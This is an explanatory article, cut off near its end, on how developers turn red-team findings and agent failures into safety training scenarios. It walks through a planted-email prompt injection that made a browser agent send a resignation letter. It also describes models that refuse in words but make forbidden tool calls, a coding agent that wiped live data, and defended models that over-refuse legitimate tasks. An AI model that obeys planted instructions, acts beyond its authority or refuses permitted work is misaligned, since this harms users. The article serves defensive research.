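# Turning Red-Team Findings and Deployment Failures into New Safety Training Scenarios for AI Agents

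## How a discovered failure becomes a set of training scenarios

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A chatbot replies in text, while an agent opens web pages, sends email, edits files or runs commands in a terminal, then reads the results and picks its next action, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Developers train agents for safety much as they train chatbots, by putting the model through example situations and reinforcing good conduct. These examples are finite, but an agent with a browser and a mailbox can encounter almost anything. A coverage gap is a kind of situation that an agent can encounter in use but that its safety training does not prepare it for.

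Developers discover some coverage gaps when something goes wrong for a real user. They find others through red teaming, in which people or another model deliberately search for inputs or situations where a system behaves unsafely. Either way, the developer has a record of a single failure. The developer then usually writes many training scenarios that share the failure's underlying cause, retrains the model on them, and searches for failures again. One full pass is called a round, and the repeated cycle is called the find-and-fix loop.

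The trajectory of an agent run is the record of its instructions, every tool call and result, and the final answer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the run. The outcome is usually what matters for safety, because an agent can tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

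### Why a model can be safe in chat and unsafe with tools

Safety training for chatbots largely teaches models to refuse harmful requests in words, and those refusals carry over badly to tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models mock tools in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, then tried to talk the models into misusing them. In one run, a model refused a request in its reply, citing data protection rules, while its tool calls queried and exported the same data. All six models had runs in which they refused in text but made the forbidden tool calls. Even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) required the models to verify authorisation before calling any tool, 219 such cases remained.

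In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how models respond to harmful requests in chat and with tools. They tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on matched versions of each request, one in plain chat and others with tools switched on. Among the requests a model refused in chat, they counted how often the ordinary tool version led to a forbidden call. The share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure makes it look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions also name specific tools while the chat versions don't, so some of the gap may come from wording.

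*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, offers a reason to expect the gap. A model can learn to recognise harmful text from the text itself, but the paper argues that the harm in an agent's action depends on how the authority it uses compares with the authority the user granted. For example, sending a polite resignation letter is fine if the user asked for it and harmful if they didn't. The paper concludes that training cannot make actions safe, and that developers should instead enforce least privilege outside the model, giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the user's request and the origin of each instruction often appear in what the model reads, and training could teach the model to use them. The paper's objection is stronger when nothing in the context shows the limits of the agent's authority, for instance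 when someone has left live credentials in a test environment.

### From one email to its cause

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to override the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case involving the agent in the company's Atlas browser. OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, acting as the attacker, put an email in a user's inbox containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instruction as authoritative, and sent the letter instead of writing the reply.

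Suppose a developer wants to turn that one run into training material. The work starts with a usable record. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents in offline test environments, and they write down each report as a claim with five parts:

$$C = \langle T, E, H, a^*, h \rangle$$

An agent with task $T$, working in an environment $E$ that contains a hazard $H$, takes an action $a^*$ that causes harm $h$. In the email example, $T$ is drafting an out-of-office reply, $E$ is a mailbox with contacts and a working send function, $H$ is the planted message, $a^*$ is sending the resignation letter, and $h$ is its arrival in the CEO's inbox. Filling in these variables is tedious, but it catches errors. When Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against primary sources, they had to correct 76.

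Next the developer reproduces the failure, and once is not enough, because the same model on the same input can act differently from run to run. Wang and colleagues build two copies of the environment that differ only in the hazard, run the agent many times in both, and compare how often harm occurs:

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

Here $M$ is the model, and $do(\cdot)$ means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of just observing it. Across their replications, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. For the resignation email, a fair control would replace it with a message of about the same length, from the same sender and in the same place in the inbox, but with no instruction. A small number of runs can miss a substantial harm rate. If an agent does no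 harm in 15 runs, the 95% upper bound on its true harm rate is still about 20%, and after 30 such runs it is about 11%.

Reproducing the failure shows that the planted message as a whole matters, but not which part of the situation caused the harm. Someone reading the trajectory might blame the message's urgent tone, its place at the top of the inbox, the CEO's address in the contact list, or the vagueness of the user's request. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that happened to be present. The remedy is to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. Wang and colleagues did a version of this on 208 harmful sessions. A single edit at the first harmful step removed the harm in 118 of them but not in the other 90.

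Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, test whether an error is general to the agent or specific to one task. They write sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the domain, data, tools or output format, and run the same agent on them. If the error recurs in at least two thirds of three or more siblings, they count it as a behaviour of the agent. If it recurs in none, they count it as specific to the original task, and they treat anything in between as weak evidence. The rule leans towards finding general behaviour, because a sibling counts as a recurrence if the error appears in any one of several attempts. Three siblings is also a small sample. Still, the rule gives developers a reason to drop a failure that nobody can reproduce.

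Siblings also help separate what is essential in the failure from what can vary. In the resignation case, the CEO, the letter and the out-of-office reply all look incidental. Four conditions seem essential. The agent reads text from somebody else while doing a task for the user; the text contains an instruction to take some action; the user neither requested that action nor left the decision to the text's author; and the agent has a tool to carry it out. If a developer changes everything else and the failure still occurs, those variations can form the basis of a scenario family.

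Some failures should leave the loop before that point. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that improves small models in production. It splits the logs into failures and passes, clusters the failures, and labels each cluster as fixable by training or external to the model. For example, a mail server that drops messages would produce many failed trajectories that training could not fix. The system retrains the model only after probing the live version to confirm that the weakness is systematic.

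### Building the family

A scenario is one training or test situation. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) specifies each scenario by the agent's role and task, the state of the environment, the available tools, the attacker, and the rule for judging the result. A scenario family is a set of scenarios that share one underlying failure. For each family, the paper specifies the failure mechanism, the boundary between safe and unsafe, an example path on each side of that boundary, suitable kinds of tools and pressure, and the judging criteria. This specification keeps a model that writes new scenarios from drifting into a different problem.

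The simplest way to fill a family is a grid. Take the resignation email and let four features vary.

| Feature | Values for training | Value to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is planted | email, calendar invitation, shared document | web page |
| Tool the agent misuses | send email, share a file, create a calendar event | submit a web form |
| What the user asked for | draft an out-of-office reply, summarise unread mail, arrange a client meeting | book a hotel |
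| What the attacker wants | a false statement in the user's name, private data | the user's money |

That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 combinations, including OpenAI's original attack. Most of the others can be made plausible. For example, an agent can resign on its user's behalf by sharing a letter with the CEO, inviting the CEO to a meeting about the user's last day, or filing the form on the personnel website. It is harder to make sure the agent reaches the planted text. Wang and colleagues require that an ordinary attempt at the task run into the hazard, and an agent drafting an out-of-office reply has no obvious reason to open a web page. The scenario writer can fix that by having the user mention a template on the company's intranet, or drop the combination.

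Crossing features like this is standard practice in benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment for prompt injection, pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker goal in that environment. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does the same in three environments, which have 20 user tasks each and 9, 9 and 10 attacker goals, for a total of 560 cases.

Each cell then needs many versions. Jia and colleagues have people write seven complete scenarios for every family, which a language model expands to 100 candidates. A filter discards the faulty ones and keeps 60, limiting how many share a domain, theme or kind of tool. Together with the seven written by people, this gives 67 scenarios per family, or 1,072 across sixteen families. For the email, the versions would differ in sender, tone, length, language and phrasing. It would be sensible to make some of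 the planted instructions read like routine office mail, without the usual attack vocabulary.

The developer should hold out every cell that contains a value from the table's last column, keeping those cells out of both training and the search for failures. Holding out only randomly chosen cells would be a weak test, because the model would have seen every value of every feature in some other combination. Leaving out the four values in the last column reduces the training grid to 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 cells. Setting aside nine of these at random as well leaves 45 to train on, and the 192 cells divide as follows.

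| Cells | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 45 | Whether the training took at all (with fresh wordings) |
| Familiar values, new combination | 9 | Whether the model memorised particular combinations |
| One unfamiliar value | 81 | Whether the fix survives a new place, tool, request or aim |
| Two or more unfamiliar values | 57 | Whether it survives a situation that is mostly new |

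The 81 cells with one unfamiliar value are the most informative because a failure there points to a single feature. If the model resists everything except web forms, the developer knows to investigate web forms. Once anyone trains on those failures, the cells are no longer held out, so the next round needs new ones.

### Grading the runs and choosing what to teach

A verifier is the program or model that judges a trajectory. Anthropic's guide compares three kinds of grader: code, which is cheap and reproducible but can wrongly fail an agent that finds a valid solution the test's author did not foresee; a language model with a rubric, which can grade open-ended work but needs calibration against people; and human experts, who are slow and expensive. In the resignation case, code can do most of the grading by checking the final state of the mock mailbox.

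The grader has to check whether the agent sent any message the user didn't ask for and whether a draft out-of-office reply exists. The second check is needed because an agent that does nothing would pass the first. For the same reason, papers on prompt injection report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they want, and utility, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes.

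Verifiers are software and have bugs. Huang and colleagues admit a test only if a known good solution passes, an agent that takes no action fails, and a separate reviewer finds no shortcuts or missing requirements. *Semantic Overlays*, a 2026 paper on a prompt-injection defence, adds a check that removes the injection and tests whether the attack metric still fires. The check takes one extra run per case, and the paper reports that it exposed faults in existing injection benchmarks. For example, a verifier that searched outgoing mail for the word "resign" would fail this check if a user's out-of-office reply mentioned a colleague's resignation. Bad grading can also hide good behaviour on a large scale. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model went from 42% to 95% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench after the company fixed grading bugs and ambiguous tasks and loosened the software scaffold around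 the model.

The developer now needs an example of what the agent should have done. For prompt injection there is a neat source. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, let the original model do the task with no injection present and record its behaviour, then train a copy to behave the same way when the injection is there. At each point $i$ in the run the original model gives a probability distribution $q_i$ over the next token (roughly, the next word fragment). The training minimises

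$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c'_i)\big), \qquad c'_i \in \{c_i, \tilde{c}_i\}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the copy's distribution, $c_i$ is the clean history of the run up to that point, $\tilde{c}_i$ is the same history with the injection inserted, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The target $q_i$ stays the same whether the injection is there or not. Applied to the resignation case, the original model drafts an out-of-office reply with a harmless inbox, and the copy learns to do just that with the malicious email added. The matched control from the reproduction step thus does double duty as a source of target behaviour.

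On AgentDojo this cut the attack success rate of Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, from 39.5% to 1.0%. Utility without an attack fell by one point, and utility under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. An earlier training method, SecAlign++, was similarly robust but lowered utility by seven points. The attacks did not adapt to the trained model, so the 1.0% applies only to a fixed set of attacks. Even at that rate, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 63% of the time.

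This trick works only when the right behaviour is the same with and without the injection. Many agent failures involve no attacker, and the right behaviour can depend on the hazard itself. One of Wang and colleagues' replications concerns a coding agent that wiped a live site's data by running a project's tests, which shared a database with the site. Without the shared database, running the tests is correct, so copying the clean behaviour would train the agent to repeat the mistake. The target has to be a different action, such as asking the user first, and somebody has to write or select it.

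### Look-alikes, and two ways to get the abstraction wrong

A model that trains only on attacks can learn to treat anything resembling one as an attack. Over-refusal is the name for this: the agent refuses or abandons legitimate tasks because they look like unsafe ones. The usual protection is to add benign look-alikes. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, pair every unsafe trajectory with a harmless twin that has the same goal and the same opening steps and differs in a single permission, recipient, action or fact about where something came from. (They are training a monitor that watches an agent, but the pairing works for training the agent itself.) Twins for the resignation email might include these:

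- The user asks the agent to send a resignation letter whose text is in a draft in the mailbox. Sending it is correct.
- The user asks for an out-of-office reply, and an email from the personnel department asks staff to name a deputy in such replies. The agent should follow it.
- The user asks the agent to report the malicious email to the security team. The agent should forward it and leave the CEO alone.

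Gu and colleagues also write one round of data-building as a formula, which is a compact description of this half of the loop:

$$\mathcal{D}_{k+1} = \mathcal{D}_k \cup \mathrm{Verify}\Big(\mathrm{Author}\big(\mathcal{P},\ \mathcal{F}_k \cup \mathrm{Gap}(\mathcal{D}_k)\big)\Big)$$

In round $k$, $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the training set and $\mathcal{F}_k$ is the log of failures during training on it. $\mathrm{Gap}(\mathcal{D}_k)$ lists the risk categories that still have too few examples, and $\mathcal{P}$ is a pool of goals, roles and tools. Language models write new cases from these inputs, and a reviewer model discards those it cannot confirm. The formula therefore relies partly on a risk taxonomy set in advance, as well as on observed failures.

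What the model learns from a family of scenarios depends on how broadly the developer defines it, and the definition can be too narrow or too broad. If it is too narrow, the model learns to recognise one particular email. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that earlier work had trained to resist injections. Their training data was full of stock phrases telling the model to ignore previous instructions. On a general-knowledge test with two harmless questions in each prompt, Llama 3 rejected the second question 4% of the time without defence training and 90% of the time with it, apparently because the attacks in the training data tended to come late in the prompt. Inserting a single word that is common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", raised false refusals by up to 50%, while other technical words of similar length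 did not. All of these test prompts were harmless, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an attack gets through when it comes early and avoids the trigger words.

If the training scenarios draw the boundary too broadly, the model learns to ignore every instruction it finds in a document. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, the user tells the agent to change a password from start to finish without further help. The service emails a verification code, which the agent can access through a tool. The original model enters the code. The model with defence training stops and asks the user for it, because its training discouraged acting on what tool outputs suggest and rarely rewarded doing so when that was right. Agents often need to act on tool outputs in ordinary use. AgentDyn points out that most instructions in third-party content, such as a checkout page asking the shopper to log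 in, are harmless and necessary. When its tasks included such instructions, some filters that look for injected text drove the agent's success rate close to zero.

Sometimes the right boundary is unclear even to a careful person. If the developer or the user tells the agent to follow the steps in a document, the document's author gains some of their authority, and a malicious step then runs with that authority. The defence in *Semantic Overlays* lets such steps through, and its documentation compares the situation to server code that executes untrusted input. For much the same reason, OpenAI advises users against asking the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. A scenario family needs examples near this boundary, and the developer has to decide the right answer before the verifier can enforce it.

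### Training, testing and keeping the old cases

Once the scenarios, verifiers, targets and look-alikes are ready, the developer trains the model, typically by fine-tuning it on good trajectories or by reinforcement learning, which rewards runs that the verifier accepts. OpenAI prioritizes attacks that currently succeed against the agent. It also uses the attack records to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. After training, the developer tests the model on the held-out cells, the look-alikes and a general test of usefulness.

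Every solved case goes into a regression suite, a set of tests that the developer reruns on each new version to see whether old failures have come back. Anthropic's guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and moving tests that an agent has mastered into the regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100%. Wang and colleagues built their replications for this use, and rerunning them to audit a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. The suite only detects old failures, so a perfect score on the resignation email doesn't show whether the agent would resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A model trained on the exact cases in the suite may also pass them from memory, so the suite should include a few unseen variants of each old failure.

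### Three questions for the evidence

The natural measure of how fast the loop converges is failures found per round, but that count depends on how hard the red team looks. *X-AgentRed* (2026) compared three automated search methods on the same four agents, and the methods found 192, 105 and 27 harmful scenarios. A developer using the weakest method would have thought the agents about seven times safer than a developer using the strongest would. Failures per round are therefore informative only if search effort is held fixed, preferably with a method that improves as the agent does. It also helps to count new families of failures separately from new examples of known ones.

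To find out whether a closed gap stays closed, the developer can measure the attack success rate on a family before and after the agent gets new tools or new kinds of task, attackers change their methods, or the developer swaps the underlying model. If the rate was low and rises after the change, the gap has reopened. Without a measurement from before the change, the developer can't distinguish a reopened gap from a failure that was always there in an untested cell. In the resignation grid, the developer would test web forms on the day it finishes training on email, and again when the browser agent gets its next set of tools.

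The share of real situations that the scenarios cover is the hardest to measure because nobody has a full list of those situations. Some frameworks use a list of risks as a stand-in. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a Risk Coverage Score built from scenarios that span the categories of a published risk repository, but a situation missing from the repository cannot lower the score. Test suites can also be unbalanced in ways that a list of risks would not reveal. AgentDyn reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, which real work often requires. It is better to measure coverage against a sample of what agents do in deployment, weighted by how often each situation occurs and how much harm it could cause. Anthropic treats production monitoring as the ground truth for how agents perform, though logs contain only the situations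 that users and attackers have already produced.

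## What theory says about how fast a find-and-fix loop converges

Older results cover parts of the find-and-fix loop, but no single theory covers all of it. Robotics researchers worked out how quickly a learner improves when an expert corrects its own mistakes. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey has missed, which is nearly the same problem as estimating how many kinds of failure a developer has missed. Game theorists know a good deal about whether two opponents who keep adapting to each other eventually reach stable strategies. Language-model agents violate at least one assumption behind each of these results, so the theory is more useful for identifying what slows the loop down than for predicting how many rounds it will take.

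### Correcting a learner's own mistakes

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert. Suppose the expert demonstrates a task of $T$ steps, and the trained copy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert encountered. The first mistake can take the copy into a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to follow, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. That first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and lead to up to $T$ wrong actions, so the expected number of mistakes per run can grow with $T^2\epsilon$ rather than $T\epsilon$.

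On a 100-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the copy makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per run if mistakes stay isolated, and 4.9 if the first mistake makes every later step wrong too. At 200 steps, the average doubles to 0.2 for isolated mistakes but nearly quadruples to 18.8 for compounding ones.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert first demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a model on the demonstrations. The model then attempts the task, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached. The developer adds these corrections to the demonstrations, trains a new model on all the data, and repeats the process with the new model. Over the rounds, the dataset accumulates situations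 that the model's own behaviour leads to, including the aftermath of its mistakes.

The theorem is that after enough rounds at least one of the models, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate a single model could have achieved if fitted, in hindsight, to the situations from all $N$ rounds. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

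If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, such as by closing a folder the agent opened by accident, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. But when one action can spoil the rest of the run, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of the length. For example, even a perfect expert can't take back a resignation letter that the agent has already sent to the CEO. DAgger's advantage is therefore smallest for irreversible actions, which matter most in safety training.

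The number of rounds in the theorem grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, assuming unlimited runs per round. With only a few runs per round, the proven number rises to the order of $u^2T^2\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For $T = 100$, $u = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that gives 100 rounds in the first case and 30,000 in the second, ignoring constants the theorem doesn't specify. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might reduce the second figure to the order of $T\log(1/\delta)$, or about 300.

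These are worst cases, and the loop converged much faster in experiments. In a kart-racing game, where one lap is about 1,000 steering decisions, the DAgger driver almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and never after fifteen. A driver trained only on human laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, a player trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the training data had no example of Mario standing next to a wall.

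Safety training for agents can have the same gap. The prompt-injection defence of Dhouib and colleagues teaches the agent to ignore an attack when it first appears, but the training examples don't seem to include cases where the agent has already started to obey. DAgger would add such examples by letting the trained agent run and continue after it fails, then labelling each step.

Other assumptions are harder to meet. DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any situation, but people may disagree about what an agent should do when it has half-completed a suspicious payment. The proof also requires a loss function with a single smooth minimum (strong convexity), which large neural networks don't have in training. It assumes a fixed environment, while attackers change their methods. Finally, $\epsilon_N$ need not approach zero. If the collection contains legitimate and malicious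 instructions that look identical to the model, no number of rounds will teach it to tell them apart.

Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee holds for some model in the sequence, not necessarily the last one, so Ross and colleagues choose the best model using validation data. A developer who always ships the newest version, or who retrains only on the newest failures, is not following the procedure the theorem covers.

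### Estimating what the search has missed

A failure has to occur before anyone can correct it, and rare failures take many runs to show up. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1 - 0.999^n$. That is about 10% after 100 runs, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after roughly 3,000. But an agent that does a million runs a day would produce this failure about 1,000 times daily.

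The same arithmetic also gives a stopping rule, which statisticians call the rule of three. If $n$ runs in a row turn up nothing new, then with 95% confidence fewer than about $3/n$ of future runs will. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to collecting conversations for an agent, where 150 in a row without a new kind of decision means that fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one. The 95% is only approximate if the developer checks after every conversation. The count has to restart when the mix of tasks changes, and presumably also when the agent gets a new tool.

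*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) derives a bound of the same kind and lists conditions that invalidate it, including strong dependence between cases, selective filtering and unreported incidents. The rate of discovery may fall only because people have stopped reporting. Red teams face a similar dependence problem, since a hundred paraphrases of one attack provide much less information than a hundred separate attempts.

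Most red teams do find things, and what they find carries information about what they haven't found. Suppose a team has collected 100 findings and sorted them into 40 families. Twenty families appeared once, ten appeared twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 60 findings. The Good–Turing estimator, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, puts the chance that the next finding belongs to a new family at

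$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{20}{100} = 20\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of families seen once and $n$ is the number of findings. To see why this works, pull one finding at random out of the pile. There is a 20% chance that it is the only member of its family, and in that case it would have been new to somebody who had only the other 99. With 100 findings the typical error of the estimate is below about ten percentage points.

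The Chao1 estimator, from ecology, turns the same counts into a minimum for the total number of families. With $S$ families found so far and $f_2$ of them seen twice,

$$\hat S = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 40 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 10} = 60$$

So the team has probably found no more than two thirds of the families its method can find. The true total could be much higher, because the counts contain no information about extremely rare families. A related formula predicts that another 100 findings would add about 13 new families, compared with 40 from the first 100, and that the next finding would then have about a 7% chance of revealing a new family.

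Those figures describe searching without fixing. Now suppose the 100 findings came from 5,000 runs, a failure rate of 2%. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new family is $20/5{,}000$, or 0.4%. If the developer fixed all 40 known families perfectly and changed nothing else, the failure rate would therefore fall from 2% to about 0.4%. One round would remove four fifths of the failures, but later rounds would need many more runs to find each family behind the remaining fifth. Early progress should therefore be quick even when many families remain.

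Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these estimators to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The species here were paths through the program's code. In a week-long run on an image-processing library, the fuzzer covered an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach after 12 hours and about 64 million inputs, about 98% after 24 hours, and 99.7% by the end of the week. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, write that finding linearly more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines, so each additional bug per day might mean doubling the hardware. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that the discovery of failure modes in language models follows a similar logarithmic curve within a fixed domain, though nobody has yet measured it.

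Three conditions limit what a red team can take from these formulas.

- The estimates cover only what the search can reach. Böhme compares this to a net that lets through any species smaller than its mesh. If the red team never plants an attack in a calendar invitation, 60 families is an estimate for a world without calendar attacks.
- Each family has to keep roughly the same chance of turning up. Many fuzzers break this by keeping inputs that led somewhere new and mutating them, and automated red-teaming tools do much the same with successful attacks. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that the chance of hitting a given error then rises during the search, and developed estimators to allow for it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*,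 note that the standard estimators have tended to come out too low and set out a plan to test whether this feedback is the reason. Retraining changes the chances on purpose, so a developer should compute the estimate afresh in each round, for one frozen model and one search method.
- Somebody has to decide what counts as a family. If every finding is its own family, Good–Turing gives 100%. If all the findings are "the agent followed a planted instruction", it gives zero.

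### Unseen-failure estimates for language models

Nobody seems to have published an unseen-species estimate for red-team findings against a language model. The closest work, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), uses ordinary sessions. Its method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop testing whenever it is low enough, which the simple rule of three does not allow.

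One experiment applied the method to 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model judged which sessions contained concrete failures and described them, and clustering the descriptions gave 538 categories. The experiment then drew sessions at random from this set, so the true chance of a new failure was known at every point. That chance started at about 15% and was still only somewhat below 10% after 3,000 sessions. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. A variant that relied on a cheap automatic judge, with occasional checks against true labels, needed only 896 such labels but 8,943 sessions. The decline is slow partly because the categories are narrow, with 538 of them for about a thousand candidate failures. Still, if the sessions are typical, real failures of coding agents have a long tail of kinds that occur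 once.

A developer can apply the method to the find-and-fix loop by counting a failure as "seen" if some fix already in place would prevent it. The bound then covers failures that no existing fix would prevent. But the proof requires that a seen failure never become unseen again, so the guarantee no longer holds if retraining undoes an old fix. The bound also gives every failure equal weight, regardless of how much harm it does. As Li and colleagues point out, no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

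Two other papers address related questions. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the probability that a red team has broken through an agent's safeguards at least once after trying a given number of strategies. The curve distinguishes an agent that fails on the second strategy from one that fails on the twentieth, but it doesn't estimate how many kinds of failure remain. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing reasoning to the deployment of machine-learning systems in sensing, and extends it to situations for which the data contain some examples but too few. Any developer who records how often each family of failures turns up could easily apply the basic formulas to red-team findings, but keeping the search method and family definitions constant would be harder.

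### When the attacker adapts

Sampling theory treats failures as a fixed population, but an attacker looks for whatever still works after the latest fix, which can keep the find-and-fix loop going indefinitely.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a find-and-fix loop can cycle instead of converging. Suppose each side trains only against the other's latest move. The attacker opens with rock, so the developer trains the defender to play paper. The attacker finds scissors, the defender moves to rock, the attacker to paper, the defender to scissors, and the attacker returns to rock. Each patch worked perfectly against the attack that prompted it, so a chart of success against the most recent attack would show a perfect record, even though the first attack succeeds again after three patches.

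An agent could cycle in the same way if it confirmed payment requests by trusting one source at a time. After training against forged sender addresses, it relies on the linked web page. Attackers then fake the page, and after the next patch the agent relies on the attached invoice. When attackers forge invoices, another patch leads the agent to rely on the sender's address again.

In fictitious play, each side responds to the whole history of the other's moves instead of the latest one. In two-player zero-sum games (one side's gain is the other's loss) with finitely many moves, the mix of moves each side has played converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is a third of each move. Convergence can be slow. If both sides open with rock and keep their current move when another is equally good, the most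 common move makes up 53% of the history after 19 rounds and still 42% after 85. The current move also never stops cycling, though the stretches between changes get longer. This matters because a developer normally ships the current model, not an average of all the earlier ones.

The double oracle method keeps a pool of strategies for each side. Each round, it solves the game using only those pools to find each side's best mix of strategies, then adds to each pool the strongest reply to the other side's mix. It stops when neither side has a better reply outside its pool. In rock-paper-scissors, if both pools start with only rock, the first round adds paper and the second adds scissors. In the third round, the best mix is a third of each, and the method stops because neither side has a better reply. If the set of strategies is finite, the method must eventually stop, because each unfinished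 round adds a new one. But the possible attacks on an agent are practically endless. The method also assumes a perfect search for the strongest reply, and the seven-fold gap between the best and worst search methods in *X-AgentRed* shows how far real red teams are from that.

In rock-paper-scissors, no single move beats all three. A language model, however, sees the attack before it responds, so one model could in principle handle every attack in the pool. The payment agent, for example, could require the address, the web page and the invoice to agree. If a model cycles, the likelier cause is therefore that each round of training overwrote the last, and training on the accumulated pool addresses that directly. Attackers then have to find something new, and the speed of the loop depends on how many attacks are left to find.

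*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applied these methods to language models. It keeps populations of attacking and defending models, combines them using equilibrium solvers and fictitious play, and measures the diversity of the attacks so that the attackers don't all end up using the same one.

More recent work trains an attacker and a defender against each other, an approach known as self-play. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe. Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe response. If the attacker wasn't already sending that prompt, it would gain by switching to it, and if it was, the defender would gain by refusing, so the two would not be at equilibrium. *MAGIC* (2026) proves a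 similar result for a game in which the attacker moves first. It uses a stricter equilibrium that requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

Both theorems apply only if training reaches the equilibrium. Neither shows that it does, or how many rounds it would take, and there is no such assurance for large neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model that scores the responses, so neither player gets a signal about unsafe responses that the reward model scores as safe. A defender that refused everything would also meet the guarantee if the reward model counted refusals as safe. The proofs also cover only games with one prompt and one response, while an agent takes many steps in an environment that an attacker may have altered at several points.

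The most common practical worry is that the attacker stops exploring. When successful attacks become rare during self-play, the defender may have become robust, or the attacker may be repeating a few attacks that the defender has learned to counter. The training curves look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer can test the defender against an attacker that played no part in the training and keep the trained attacker as a testing tool. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) recommends keeping the attacker its own method produces for this purpose.

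## Experiments that repeat the loop over several rounds

In theory, a find-and-fix loop should make quick progress at first and then leave a long tail of rare failures. Since late 2025, several groups have tested this by running the loop in the laboratory, nearly always with small open-weight models.

### From offensive messages to jailbreaks

The procedure predates AI agents. In 2019, Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook trained a classifier to detect offensive messages in dialogue. They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label harmless, retrained it on the messages it missed, and asked the crowdworkers to try again with the new version. They called this "build it, break it, fix it". In the general method, now known as dynamic adversarial data collection, people write examples that defeat the current model, and the developer trains the next model on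 them.

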